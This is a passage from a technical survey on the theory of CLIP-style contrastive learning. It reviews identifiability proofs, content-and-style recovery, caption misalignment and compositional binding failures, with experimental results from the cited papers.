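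With this structure, an efficient algorithm called belief propagation computes the probability of each root value from the leaves. It starts at the pixels or words, calculates how well each possible value of a parent explains its children, and passes the result up one level at a time. The two lists of root probabilities, one from the image and one from the caption, are enough to compute the density ratio. Oko and colleagues prove that a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, can imitate the algorithm with one block of layers per level. Their score is the logarithm of a weighted inner product of the two lists, which has the same form as the density ratio for discrete topics. CLIP's plain inner product would generally need longer embeddings to match it.

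For trees with $L$ levels and at most $m$ children per node, the transformers that best fit $n$ training samples have an excess loss of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{S^2L^{11}m^2}{n}},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The number of leaves grows exponentially with $L$, so the amount of data needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of the image size. This is the real content of the result. The numbers themselves are out of reach. In the simulations that accompany the theorem, $S$ is 10, $L$ is 4 and $m$ is 3, so an "image" has 81 leaves. Training used about 3.8 million pairs, for which the formula gives 31 nats. A model that scores every pair equally has an excess loss of at most 4.6 nats in this world, since the root has only ten values. Oko and colleagues do not present the bound as the tightest possible.

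The tree model also violates the assumption about labels when the label is the root, which is the obvious class label for an image. Oko and colleagues require every value of a child to be possible for every value of its parent, so a caption never fully determines the root, and the image can always add information about it. Image and root are therefore dependent given the caption, and the zero-shot guarantee does not apply. The guarantee does apply to labels that one can read off the caption, such as whether it mentions a dog.

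In the simulations, five-layer transformers trained with the ordinary contrastive loss ended with a loss clearly above the minimum, but their zero-shot predictions were close to the best possible, much closer than those of one-layer transformers. When Oko and colleagues added a term to the loss that steered the layers towards belief propagation, the excess loss fell almost to zero. Networks of this size can therefore represent a nearly optimal score, although ordinary training did not produce one.

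Oko and colleagues also trained networks at one noise level and tested them at others. The steered networks performed almost exactly like belief propagation tuned to the training noise level. The ordinary networks deviated further from it in both contrastive loss and zero-shot classification. Oko and colleagues leave open whether trained CLIP encoders do anything like belief propagation.

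## Proofs that training recovers the factors image and caption share

Proofs of identifiability are about what the embeddings contain, whatever the later task, while the zero-shot guarantees bound the error on a given set of labels.

### Why single images are not enough

Independent component analysis (ICA) searches for independent hidden factors behind observed data. If each observation is a weighted sum of the factors, ICA can succeed as long as at most one factor has a normal distribution. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) explains that this condition no longer helps when the observations are a nonlinear function of the factors, because a function applied to one factor at a time can give that factor any distribution, including a normal one.

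The ambiguity from rotating two normally distributed factors also arises with other distributions. If a dog's size and the time of day are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, one can stretch both scales until the factors are normal, rotate the plane by 45 degrees, and squeeze the scales back. The two new numbers are again independent and uniform, but each depends on both size and time of day.

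An older recipe, the Darmois construction, produces false factors directly from the data. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) describes it as repeated use of conditional cumulative distributions. For two measurements $x_1$ and $x_2$ of a photograph, it gives

$$y_1=P(X_1\le x_1),\qquad y_2=P(X_2\le x_2\mid X_1=x_1).$$

If $x_1$ is brightness and $x_2$ is the amount of brown, $y_1$ is the share of all photographs that are at most as bright as this one, and $y_2$ is the share of equally bright photographs that are at most as brown. Both are uniformly distributed, and they are independent because $y_2$ has the same distribution at every level of brightness. Brightness could therefore be mistaken for a hidden factor, although it depends on both the dog and the time of day. Starting with brown instead gives a different pair of false factors. *Identifiability of latent-variable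 and structural-equation models* (2023) adds that first replacing $x_1$ with other functions of both measurements gives many more such pairs.

A second view helps rule out false descriptions because a description must fit the pairs as well as the single photographs. If each pair shows the same dog at different times of day, then in the true description the dog's size stays fixed within each pair and the other number changes. In the rotated description both numbers change, so the pairs rule it out. They don't rule out a description that uses the logarithm of the dog's size, which also stays fixed. How much ambiguity remains depends on the assumptions made about the pairs.

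### Factors on a sphere

Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, assume that every factor may change between the two views, but only in a specific way. The factors form a point $z$ on the unit sphere in $N$ dimensions, and all points are equally likely. The partner $\tilde z$ comes from a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a bell-shaped cluster around $z$:

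$$p(\tilde z\mid z)\propto e^{\kappa\, z\cdot\tilde z}$$

A larger $\kappa$ makes the cluster tighter. The same generator turns $z$ and $\tilde z$ into images, and no two points give the same image. One encoder processes both images.

With unlimited negatives, the encoder that minimises the contrastive loss recovers $z$ up to a rotation or reflection. The density ratio shows why. Since all points are equally likely, the ratio is a constant times $e^{\kappa z\cdot\tilde z}$, and an optimal score equals its logarithm up to a constant and the temperature. Let $h(z)$ be the embedding of the image generated from $z$. If the scales match, which for embeddings of length 1 means a temperature of $1/\kappa$, then

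$$h(z)\cdot h(\tilde z)=z\cdot\tilde z$$

for all pairs of points. Now take $N$ perpendicular directions $e_1,\dots,e_N$. Their embeddings are also perpendicular and have length 1, so they can serve as coordinate axes for the embedding space:

$$h(z)=\sum_i\big(h(z)\cdot h(e_i)\big)\,h(e_i)=\sum_i z_i\,h(e_i)$$

The embedding is a linear function of the true factors $z$ that preserves all angles, so it is a rotation or reflection of them. A linear probe on the embeddings can therefore do anything a linear probe on the true factors could.

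Zimmermann and colleagues prove a similar result for factors in a box, where the density of $z$'s partner decreases with its distance from $z$ and the loss measures distance the same way. For example, if the distance is the sum of absolute differences between coordinates, training recovers each factor separately, apart from order, sign and scale. Rotations that mix the factors change this distance, although they preserve straight-line distance.

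In a test with ten factors and a random invertible network as the generator, a linear regression from the embeddings explained 99.4% of the variance in the true factors when the assumptions held. It still explained at least 98.1% when the factors were not uniform or the partners followed another distribution, compared with 62% to 68% for a regression from the raw observations. Recovery collapsed when the factors as a whole were more tightly clustered than the partners around a given point, because positive pairs then look no more alike than negative ones.

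Matthes, Han and Shen (2023), in *Towards a Unified Framework of Contrastive Learning for Disentangled Representations*, prove that the factors need not be uniform, or even independent. In their model the partner's density is

$$p(\tilde s\mid s)=\frac{Q(\tilde s)}{Z(s)}\,e^{-d(s,\tilde s)},$$

where $d$ is a known distance, $Q$ makes some partners more likely than others, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking the logarithm of the density ratio gives

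$$\log r=-d(s,\tilde s)+\log\frac{Q(\tilde s)}{p(\tilde s)}-\log Z(s).$$

The last two terms each depend on only one member of the pair. Matthes and colleagues learn these terms with small extra networks and add their outputs to the score. The main encoder then only has to account for the distance, and it recovers the factors up to a linear map and a shift. The proof covers four contrastive losses, including InfoNCE and a modified spectral loss. Using InfoNCE without the extra networks amounts to assuming that $Q$ is proportional to $p$.

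In practice that assumption hardly mattered. With correlated factors and a checkerboard pattern for $Q$, InfoNCE scored 99.87% on recovering individual factors when it used an extra network and 99.82% when a constant replaced it. All four losses did worse when there were many factors or when partners were very close to the original.

Matthes and colleagues think the model could easily be extended to two kinds of data by giving each its own generator. The extended model would still require every factor to appear in both views, and a known distance to describe how each factor changes between them. Captions are harder to fit into this model because the choice between English and French, for example, has no counterpart in the photograph.

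### Content that stays and style that changes

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, give up on recovering everything. They divide the factors into content, which is identical in both views, and style, which both views have but which can change from one to the other. Style may depend on content, and factors within each group may depend on each other. They prove that training recovers content as a block and discards style.

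This offers an explanation of SimCLR. If cropping and colour distortion change everything except the object's class, training should recover the class. Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the idea on computer-generated images of seven objects, for which they knew every hidden factor. With small crops alone, a linear classifier on the embeddings identified the object 14% of the time, no better than chance, while the embeddings predicted the background colour perfectly. The classifier's accuracy was 42% with colour distortion alone and 100% with both.

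When the researchers changed the hidden positions, colours or rotations directly and rendered a new image, the classifier reached 100% accuracy in every case. The theory matched the results better for changes to the factors than for changes to the finished picture. Cropping, for instance, leaves the background colour intact, so the model can use the same kind of shortcut as in SimCLR.

### Separate generators for image and text

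Daunhawer and colleagues extend this result to pairs of different kinds, such as images and captions. With private factors $u$ and $v$, their full model is

$$x=a(c,s,u),\qquad t=b(c,\tilde s,v).$$

Here $c$ is content, $s$ is the style in the image and $\tilde s$ is the style in the caption. The theorem of Daunhawer and colleagues rests on these assumptions:

- Content has exactly the same value in the image and in the caption.
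- The caption's style is a randomly perturbed copy of the image's style. In each pair a random subset of the style factors changes. Every style factor has some chance of changing, and its new value can fall anywhere in some range around the old one.
- The private factors are independent of each other and of everything else.
- The generators $a$ and $b$ are smooth and invertible, with smooth inverses. The image therefore determines $c$, $s$ and $u$, and the caption determines $c$, $\tilde s$ and $v$.
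- All factors are continuous, and all combinations of values are possible.

The encoders have exactly as many entries as there are content factors, and each entry lies between 0 and 1. In place of CLIP's loss, the theorem uses an objective that the loss resembles when there are unlimited negatives:

$$J(f,g)=\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-g(t)\|-\tfrac12\big[H(f(x))+H(g(t))\big]$$

The first term is the distance between an image's embedding and its caption's, and it corresponds to alignment. The differential entropy $H$ measures how widely the embeddings spread, and it corresponds to uniformity. The theorem states that any smooth encoders that minimise $J$ satisfy $f(x)=h_1(c)$ and $g(t)=h_2(c)$ for some invertible functions $h_1$ and $h_2$, so both embeddings contain all of the content $c$ and nothing else.

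The proof first shows that the minimum of $J$ is 0. $J$ cannot fall below 0 because a distance is never negative and the entropy of a distribution on the unit cube is at most 0, a value that only the uniform distribution reaches. $J$ equals 0 when each encoder inverts its generator, keeps only the content, and makes the result uniform with the Darmois construction, which is also used to show that the factors cannot be recovered from single images. All optimal encoders therefore have $f(x)=g(t)$ for essentially every pair, and their embeddings are uniform.

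Alignment then removes from the embeddings any factor that can vary while the other half of the pair stays fixed. The camera angle, for example, is a private factor of the image. When only the angle changes, the caption's embedding stays the same, so if the image's embedding changed, the two would no longer match. Because the angle is independent of the caption, such mismatches would occur with positive probability. The image's embedding therefore cannot depend on the angle, and the caption's embedding cannot depend on the choice of language for the same reason. The embeddings cannot depend on style either, because the caption's style can take a range of values for a given image, and the caption's embedding must match the image's for all of them.

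Maximizing entropy pushes the encoder's outputs toward a uniform distribution, which requires it to keep all the content that image and caption share. If the encoder dropped one of two content factors, its outputs would lie on a curve inside a square and could not be uniform. Because the encoder is smooth, it also cannot fold the content so that two different values get the same embedding. With a single content factor, a smooth function that turns back is flat at the turning point, and outputs pile up there. For several factors, Daunhawer and colleagues use a general result from Zimmermann and colleagues that, under these conditions, a smooth map onto a uniform distribution of the same dimension must be invertible.

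Recovery up to an unknown invertible function is a weaker guarantee than recovery up to a rotation. It allows embeddings that contain the class in a form no linear classifier can read, the same weakness that undermined mutual information as an explanation. The theorem therefore does not imply good linear probes, let alone good zero-shot classification. In von Kügelgen and colleagues' simulations, the embeddings were better than the theorem guarantees, and a linear regression recovered the content with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of 0.98.

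### Simulated factors and rendered scenes

Daunhawer and colleagues simulated five content factors, five style factors and five private factors for each kind of data, and used two different random networks as generators. They trained the encoders with the symmetric InfoNCE loss, then fitted a nonlinear regression to see which factors the embeddings predicted. In another test, they shuffled the content after training to remove its connection with style. The table gives the $R^2$ values.

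| Simulated data | Content | Style | Private factors | Style, after shuffling content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors, style always changes | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Independent factors, each style factor changes 75% of the time | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Same, with correlations within each group | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Same, with style dependent on content instead | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
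| Both kinds of dependence | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.39 |

The high style score in the fourth row does not contradict the theorem. Style depends on content there, so a regression can predict style from the content in the embedding, but not after shuffling. In the third row, however, half the variance in style remains predictable after shuffling. Daunhawer and colleagues attribute this to correlations that lower the effective number of content factors and leave room for style in the embedding. That is plausible, but the theorem makes no exception for correlated factors, so the loss they trained with evidently departs from $J$ in this case.

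For a test with images and text, they rendered scenes with one of seven objects and generated a sentence about each. The object's shape and its rough horizontal and vertical position were content. Its colour was style. The image showed a continuous hue, and the sentence used the nearest colour name from one of three lists, chosen at random. Rotation, lighting and background colour affected only the image, and the choice among five phrasings affected only the text.

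The embeddings predicted shape and position well once they had three or four entries, and they mostly omitted the factors private to the image. Colour appeared when the embeddings had entries to spare, which took more than four entries when the factors were independent. A classifier could also identify the phrasing with 48% to 80% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing, although under the theorem the text encoder should discard the phrasing.

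Daunhawer and colleagues trace this to discrete factors, which the theorem excludes. In further simulations, discrete style or private factors caused no problems as long as content was continuous. When content took only a few values, the embeddings also stored a good deal of style. This matters for CLIP because captions consist of words, and no smooth invertible function can turn a continuously varying position into "left", "centre" or "right". Invertibility also requires being able to recover the factors from the caption, but a caption such as "our dog" does not determine the breed. Captions that only loosely match their images need a different model.

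### The right number of entries

The theorem seems to conflict with the density-ratio result. If the colour word in a caption is a noisy version of the object's colour, colour affects how likely the image and caption are to occur together. An exact score must then depend on colour, but according to the theorem, optimal encoders ignore it.

The size of the embedding explains part of the conflict. If the embedding has exactly as many entries as there are content factors, content fills the available space. With one more entry, an embedding of content alone would occupy a lower-dimensional surface in a larger cube, and its entropy would be minus infinity. Storing some style then lowers $J$ even though it makes the alignment imperfect. Von Kügelgen and colleagues observed this in embeddings with more entries than content factors, and found that embeddings with fewer entries held only a mixture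 of the content factors.

Nobody knows how many content factors web images and captions share, and CLIP's embeddings have hundreds of entries. The claim that training keeps content is therefore better supported for CLIP than the claim that it discards style. Daunhawer and colleagues conclude that contrastive training can encode any shared factor if the embedding size is not limited. They suggest finding the right size by plotting the loss on held-out data against the number of entries. In the simulation, the curve bent clearly at the true number, five. For the rendered scenes, the curve suggested a number between two and four, and the true number was three.

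Gui, Ma and Ma (2025), in *Multi-modal contrastive learning adapts to intrinsic dimensions of shared latent variables*, argue that users need not know the intrinsic dimension of the shared factors in advance if training also adjusts the temperature. They assume that some encoders align all pairs perfectly while keeping as much shared information as possible. For continuous content, this makes the mutual information infinite, so the population loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero. They therefore divide the embedding space into finitely many cells, define near-minimisers for each level of detail, and study what remains as the cells shrink. They prove that the resulting embeddings have the same intrinsic dimension as the shared factors, however many entries the user gives the embedding vectors.

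Gui and colleagues intend the intrinsic dimension to be the smallest number of coordinates that describes the embedding, but their definition allows any measurable function between coordinates and embedding. Such a function can pack two numbers into one by interleaving their digits, which would give every non-constant embedding a dimension of 1. The definition needs a further condition, such as continuity, for the theorem to have its intended meaning.

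Their experiments are the better evidence. When the data had two shared factors and the embeddings had three entries, the estimated dimension of the embeddings settled near two. With five shared factors, it levelled off near five as the number of entries rose to 20, whether the relation between the two kinds of data was linear or nonlinear. On measurements of RNA and surface proteins from the same bone marrow cells, the estimate never exceeded ten, even with 29 entries. In the simulations the temperature fell towards zero, as the theory predicts, though CLIP's limit would stop it at 0.01.

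This does not fully solve the problem of surplus entries. In Gui and colleagues' simulations, every factor was either shared exactly or not shared at all, so there was no style to fill the surplus entries. Daunhawer and colleagues included style factors but kept the temperature at 1. A lower temperature penalises imperfect alignment more heavily and might have kept colour out of the embeddings, but neither set of simulations tests style factors with a low temperature.

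The temperature also affects how closely $J$ approximates the real loss. When similarity is measured by squared distance, the negative pairs give a smoothed estimate of entropy, and the temperature sets the width of the smoothing. Unlimited negatives remove the sampling error but leave the smoothing unchanged. The estimate is good when the smoothing width is small compared with the spread of the embeddings. If the width is large, the loss mainly rewards high variance, which two tight clusters far apart can provide just as well as a uniform spread.

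### Factors that vary by different amounts

Real pairs rarely fit either a world where all factors vary equally or one where some never vary at all. A strong crop changes an object's position a great deal, while a slight blur changes its sharpness only a little. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024), in *InfoNCE*, model this by giving each factor its own concentration $\lambda_i$:

$$p(\tilde z\mid z)\propto\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i(\tilde z_i-z_i)^2\Big)$$

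Equal values of $\lambda_i$ give Zimmermann and colleagues' model. A mixture of very large and small values approximates the division into content and style. Rusak and colleagues replace the inner product in the loss with a weighted distance and learn the weights during training. They prove that training with this loss, which they call AnInfoNCE, recovers all factors, except that factors with equal concentrations $\lambda_i$ may be rotated among themselves.

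In a simulation of such data, with five factors at a concentration of 5 and five at 25, the ordinary loss barely recovered the more variable factors, those at 5 ($R^2$ near 0), while AnInfoNCE recovered all ten. Zimmermann and colleagues had found that the ordinary loss still worked when partners followed a different distribution from the one it assumes, but in their tests all factors varied by the same amount.

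Rusak and colleagues also ran a test on photographs, whose true factors are unknown. They checked whether a linear classifier could tell from an image's embedding which alterations the image had undergone, such as a change in brightness or hue, a task on which guessing is right 50% of the time.

| Dataset | Loss | Accuracy on alterations | Accuracy on classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | InfoNCE | 57.7% | 90.9% |
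| CIFAR-10 | AnInfoNCE | 80.5% | 88.4% |
| ImageNet | InfoNCE | 74.4% | 68.2% |
| ImageNet | AnInfoNCE | 79.3% | 59.0% |

Recovering more of the factors made classification worse. These figures come from the output of the main network, before the small extra network that practitioners discard after training. The theory concerns the final output, where ImageNet accuracy fell by more, from 57.7% to 26.7%.

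Rusak and colleagues attribute the trade-off to the alterations. On rendered scenes, it disappeared when they changed the hidden factors directly or used only one kind of alteration. Combining alterations can produce partners whose distribution is far from normal, sometimes with two peaks, and no existing theorem covers this case. But good classification of real photographs requires combined alterations. With colour changes alone, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 48.6%.

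The trade-off counts against the idea that contrastive training classifies well because it recovers every factor behind the data. It fits better with the content-and-style account, in which dropping brightness and hue leaves an embedding that mostly represents the object. Rusak and colleagues suggest that this loss of style also explains why systems built on CLIP struggle with fine visual detail and with matching attributes to objects, although their experiments used pairs of images rather than images with captions.

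## Recovery of factors when captions omit or change details

The theorem of Daunhawer and colleagues requires an image and its caption to agree exactly on all the content they share. But a dog's owner may leave out the breed by writing "our dog", or get it wrong by calling a malamute a husky. Later models allow for such omissions and errors in captions, and their results differ on what training recovers.

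### Separate factors for image and caption

In *Beyond DAGs*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give the image its own factors $z_x$ and the caption its own factors $z_t$. The two sets are statistically dependent, but the model does not specify which causes which, because web pairs arise in different ways. Sometimes a person describes an existing photo, sometimes an artist illustrates an existing text, and sometimes one event prompts both. A directed acyclic graph (DAG), the usual diagram of causes, would require choosing one direction, so Liu and colleagues use an undirected link instead.

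Their main result rests on these assumptions:

- As in Zimmermann and colleagues' model, the image factors $z_x$ are uniform on the unit sphere, here in $M$ dimensions, and the caption factors cluster around them, with $p(z_t\mid z_x)\propto e^{k\,z_x\cdot z_t}$.
- Image and text have separate generators, both smooth and invertible.
- Each side may have private factors. The proof also needs these to be independent of everything else.

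The conclusion is as strong as Zimmermann and colleagues'. Optimal encoders satisfy $f(x)=Az_x$ and $g(t)=Az_t$, where $A$ is a rotation or reflection. Daunhawer and colleagues prove a weaker result, recovering the shared factors only up to an unknown invertible function.

The published proof has a gap. It assumes that optimal encoders give every image exactly the same embedding as its caption. But any $z_t$ can occur with any $z_x$ in this model, so perfect alignment would put all embeddings at a single point. The density-ratio argument for Zimmermann and colleagues' model gives a way around the problem, because it does not need perfect alignment. At a temperature of $1/k$, an optimal score satisfies

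$$f(x)\cdot g(t)=z_x\cdot z_t+\text{constant}.$$

With $M$ entries per embedding, the constant has to be zero, because any other value would require one more dimension. Both encoders must then be linear in their factors, and since all embeddings have length 1, both must apply the same rotation or reflection. The embeddings do not depend on the private factors because the density ratio does not depend on them.

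A second version extends Zimmermann and colleagues' result for factors in a box to images and text. If $p(z_t\mid z_x)$ falls exponentially with a suitable distance and the encoders' outputs also lie in a box, training recovers each factor separately. The proof requires the caption factors to be uniform as well, which is true only in the limit where they match the image factors exactly.

The stronger result on the sphere requires every coupled factor to have a counterpart in the caption and all of them to vary by the same amount. Captions that nearly always name the animal but seldom mention its collar do not meet these requirements. The result tolerates other departures. In simulations with ten coupled factors, a linear regression between embeddings and true factors had an $R^2$ of 99.5% when the assumptions held and 88.5% in the worst of ten violations. On the rendered scenes of Daunhawer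 and colleagues, recovery reached 0.97 for images but 0.75 for texts. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower text score mainly to words being discrete.

### Linear ICA on CLIP's embeddings

If CLIP's embeddings are a rotated copy of independent factors, linear ICA might undo the rotation. Liu and colleagues applied the standard FastICA algorithm to the embeddings of pretrained CLIP models, sometimes after principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the embeddings vary most. They then trained a linear classifier on a few labelled ImageNet images per class. To measure domain generalisation, they tested the same classifier on four variants of ImageNet, including sketches and artistic renditions. The table gives accuracies in percent, with the average over the four variants after the slash.

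| Image encoder | Labelled images per class | Plain embeddings | With ICA | With PCA and ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2 | 31.95 / 15.77 | 34.06 / 17.25 | 34.12 / 18.99 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1 | 32.42 / 25.02 | 34.35 / 23.77 | 35.20 / 28.68 |
| ViT-B/16 | 2 | 44.97 / 32.51 | 45.52 / 34.43 | 46.57 / 37.13 |
| ViT-B/16 | 16 | 67.17 / 47.20 | 67.96 / 50.22 | 68.12 / 49.48 |

Most of the numbers go up, but the gains must come from rescaling and discarding components, not from separating factors. FastICA first keeps the leading principal components and rescales them to equal variance, then looks for the rotation that separates the factors. That rotation cannot affect the results, because the classifier in these tests penalises the sum of its squared weights and so makes the same predictions however its inputs are rotated. With standard settings, the two methods differ only in the number of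 components they keep, which is 300 for ICA alone and 160 or 200 for PCA followed by ICA.

ICA also can't recover the factors under the theory on the sphere, because points spread evenly over a sphere look the same after any rotation, so no algorithm could identify the right rotation. Liu and colleagues nevertheless report that ICA found 16 recognisable attributes in CLIP's embeddings of face photos, a result that depends on the rotation. If those attributes are real, ICA could find them because the embeddings violate the assumption of uniform factors.

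### Details that captions omit or alter

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, model how captions omit or change details. They assume that an image reflects all of a set of semantic factors, such as shape, size and colour, while its caption is subject to two biases. Selection bias leaves a fixed set of factors out of the text, and perturbation bias sometimes replaces the values of certain other factors. If a photo shows a large black cat and the caption reads "a red cat", selection has removed the size, perturbation has changed the colour, and only the shape is preserved.

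Their theorem uses the same idealised objective $J$ as Daunhawer and colleagues, and the proof follows the same steps. The embeddings have exactly as many entries as there are intact factors. Optimal encoders then recover the intact factors as a block and drop all the others. For example, a larger cat can have the same caption, so the image's embedding cannot depend on size.

Altered factors correspond to style in the model of Daunhawer and colleagues. The treatment of omission is new, because an omitted factor may depend on factors that the caption mentions, whereas private factors in the earlier model had to be independent of all other factors.

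Under the theorem, the encoder loses colour whether captions get it wrong once in a million times or nine times in ten. This is hard to reconcile with the density ratio. If there are ten equally common colours and captions name the right one 99.9% of the time, they carry 2.29 of a possible 2.30 nats of information about colour, and an encoder that ignored colour would lose all of that information. As before, the conflict comes from the size of the embedding. CLIP's embedding has spare dimensions, so occasional errors should do little harm. Cai and colleagues also expect large datasets to average out sporadic misalignment.

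Misalignment can hurt or help, depending on the task. A general-purpose model should represent texture and emotion as well as objects, but it cannot recover a factor that captions always omit, however many pairs it is trained on. Omission helps when a factor will change between training and use. For example, a classifier trained on dogs on beaches and then used on dogs in snow cannot rely on the background if the embedding does not encode it. The theorem guarantees this benefit when the captions omit or alter exactly the factors that will shift, so whoever prepares the captions must know those factors in advance.

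The experiments support the theorem in cases where captions always omit a factor or often get it wrong. In simulations with independent factors, a regression recovered the factors that captions left intact almost perfectly and the omitted ones not at all. When the factors were correlated, some omitted ones could be partly predicted from the rest. Training on captions that kept more factors improved predictions on data like the training data. But when the distribution of two factors shifted, training on captions that omitted those two led to better predictions.

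Cai and colleagues repeated the test on photographs of objects with known colour, shape, size, background and camera height, using generated captions. On a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect prediction, intact factors scored at least 0.8, and omitted or altered ones scored 0. The captions replaced an altered factor 90% of the time, compared with 75% in the simulations. Neither experiment tests the theorem's most surprising claim, that rare errors are as destructive as frequent ones.

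### Text encoders that ignore word order

All these models treat a caption as a single vector, which hides the difference between "a white cat and a black dog" and "a black cat and a white dog". In *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens* (2025), Chen, Xiao and colleagues instead treat a caption as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each of which depends on the shared factors and the tokens before it. They prove that training can still recover the shared factors as a block, but argue that an encoder can do so while remaining insensitive to how the words combine.

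The main example from Chen, Xiao and colleagues starts with two captions that have the same meaning, "a white cat and a black dog play" and "a black dog and a white cat play". A good text encoder gives both the same embedding. Choosing the word at each position from one of these two captions can produce a third, "a white dog and a black cat play", which describes a different scene. They prove that some "pseudo-optimal" encoder reaches the same minimum loss as the good one but gives all three captions the same embedding.

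A similar mixture of "a horse on the grass" and "the grass under a horse" produces "the grass on a horse". The result for added words, as in "flowers" and "no flowers", is weaker because it assumes that the good encoder already gives both texts the same embedding, which is nearly the conclusion. The argument extends to images through the modality gap, a consistent offset between CLIP's image and text embeddings.

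If no caption ever describes a white dog and a black cat, an encoder that confuses this arrangement with a black dog and a white cat can have the same loss as one that distinguishes them, because captions that never occur do not affect the loss. If such captions do occur, and each arrangement has its own kind of photo, an encoder that merges the two loses information and has a higher population loss. The theorems therefore explain why an encoder can fail to distinguish combinations that training never covers, but failures on swaps that do appear on the web need another explanation.

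Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, offers an explanation in terms of incentives. Binding here means linking each attribute to the right object. Lo shows that with unrestricted encoders the best possible score does bind, but that the loss hardly rewards it. Take a loss with one negative caption per pair. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the negative is the true caption with its attributes swapped, and $\pi'$ the probability that an ordinary negative happens to contain the same words. Replacing a score by its average over all captions with the same words makes it blind to arrangement, and raises the loss by at most

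$$(\pi+\pi')\log 2,$$

plus a term that is tiny when captions with different words are easy to tell apart. If one negative in 100,000 has the same words as the true caption, the whole reward for binding is 0.000007 nats. Getting every binding backwards costs only about $\pi$ times the average margin between the right and the swapped caption, so a model can even end up below chance.

Encoding word order lowers the contrastive loss more when batches are larger, because a larger batch is more likely to contain another caption with the same words in a different order. With unlimited negatives, the reduction equals the information that word order adds about the image once the words are known. Suppose one caption in 100 uses words that occur equally often in two arrangements, and the photo shows which arrangement is right. Ignoring word order then raises the loss by 0.01 × log 2, or about 0.007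 nats. For captions about horses and grass, the increase is close to zero because hardly any photo shows grass on a horse.

*Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) instead attributed the problem to geometry, arguing that a space like CLIP's cannot meet certain reasonable conditions and also separate different bindings. Lo finds that reformulated versions of these requirements can all hold at once, even in few dimensions. Any proof of impossibility therefore needs a further assumption, such as one about how the text encoder combines words.

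### How blind trained models are

The benchmark Winoground pairs two images with two captions that use the same words in different orders. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) cites evidence that models like CLIP do only slightly better than chance on it. Results like this gave CLIP its reputation as a bag-of-words model, which registers the words in a caption but not how they fit together.

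According to *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), linear probes can recover which attribute belongs to which object from CLIP's text embedding alone. They can also do so from the image embedding alone, though less well as the number of objects grows. The failure occurs when the two embeddings are compared. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) traces this failure to the complexity of the rule by which the encoders build an object's representation from its concepts.

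This counts against the pseudo-optimal encoder as a description of CLIP, since that encoder gives swapped captions identical embeddings. Chen, Xiao and colleagues' own measurement is also evidence against it. They used the $\mathcal{A}$-distance, which is normally 0 when a classifier cannot distinguish two sets of embeddings and 2 when it makes no errors. The distance between captions and their swapped versions was 1.06 before training with altered captions and 1.91 afterwards. They take the lower value as a sign of a pseudo-optimal encoder, but on the usual definition it means that a classifier could already distinguish the two sets with about 76% accuracy.

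Small differences between text embeddings still limit how well a model can tell captions apart. An image embedding has length 1, so its scores for two captions cannot differ by more than the distance between the captions' embeddings. Lo measured this distance in 14 models on SugarCrepe, a benchmark in which a model must choose the correct one of two similar captions. Across the benchmark's categories, average distance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.99, and both were lowest for swapped captions. In a related test of 18 text encoders, NegCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned with swapped captions as negatives, separated such captions best relative to a theoretical ceiling, as the argument about incentives predicts.

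Describing CLIP as a "bag of words" may overstate how well it encodes spatial relations. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) applied the same probe to CLIP's text encoding and to plain word counts. On spatial relations, CLIP scored 0.066 and word counts scored 0.359, so the encoder had lost information present in the words. On colours, CLIP did better than word counts once the test excluded altered captions that still contained the old colour word.

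Recent training methods reduce the weakness unevenly. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) reports gains over CLIP of 21.9% on word order and 14.4% on relations, but only 5.8% on attributes. Chen, Xiao and colleagues added captions that they had altered twice to two existing methods that train on altered captions. Averaged over seven kinds of alteration, accuracy rose by between 0.4 and 2.9 percentage points. (Several of the averages they print do not match the individual scores.)

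*BindCLIP* (2026) instead changes the score, matching words to image regions in a way that discourages matching two words to the same region. This improved results on replaced relations by 3.39 points, while a simpler score that only adds up the best matches lowered them by 4.07. This suggests that the score has to account for which word goes with which region, in addition to using image regions.

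### A detail that captions rarely mention

Suppose dogs wear collars in ten equally common colours, unrelated to anything else in the photo, and one caption in 100 names the colour correctly. Captions then carry 0.01 × log 10, or 0.023 nats, about collar colour. An encoder that ignores it cannot reach the minimum of the population loss, but it can come within 0.023 nats. The models in this section treat the collar differently:

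| Model | Collar colour in the embedding |
|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Fully recovered if it counts as a coupled factor, absent if it counts as private. All coupled factors are equally strong, so there is nothing in between. |
| Cai and colleagues | Absent if captions never mention it. Occasional mention is outside the theorem, and they name random omission as an open problem. |
| Chen, Xiao and colleagues | Either. "A dog on the beach" and "a dog with a red collar on the beach" can describe the same photo, so an optimal text encoder may treat them alike. |

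A real model may retain a detail even if captions never mention it. *Can multimodal representation learning by alignment preserve modality-specific information?* (2025) proves that, in a linear setting, alignment loses information found in only one kind of data, but it models alignment as regression rather than contrastive training. *Aligning Multimodal Representations through an Information Bottleneck* (2025) notes that contrastive losses preserve what image and text share but are not designed to remove the rest. It finds that information found in only one of them can persist, to a degree that depends on temperature and encoder depth, and proposes an extra loss term to remove it.

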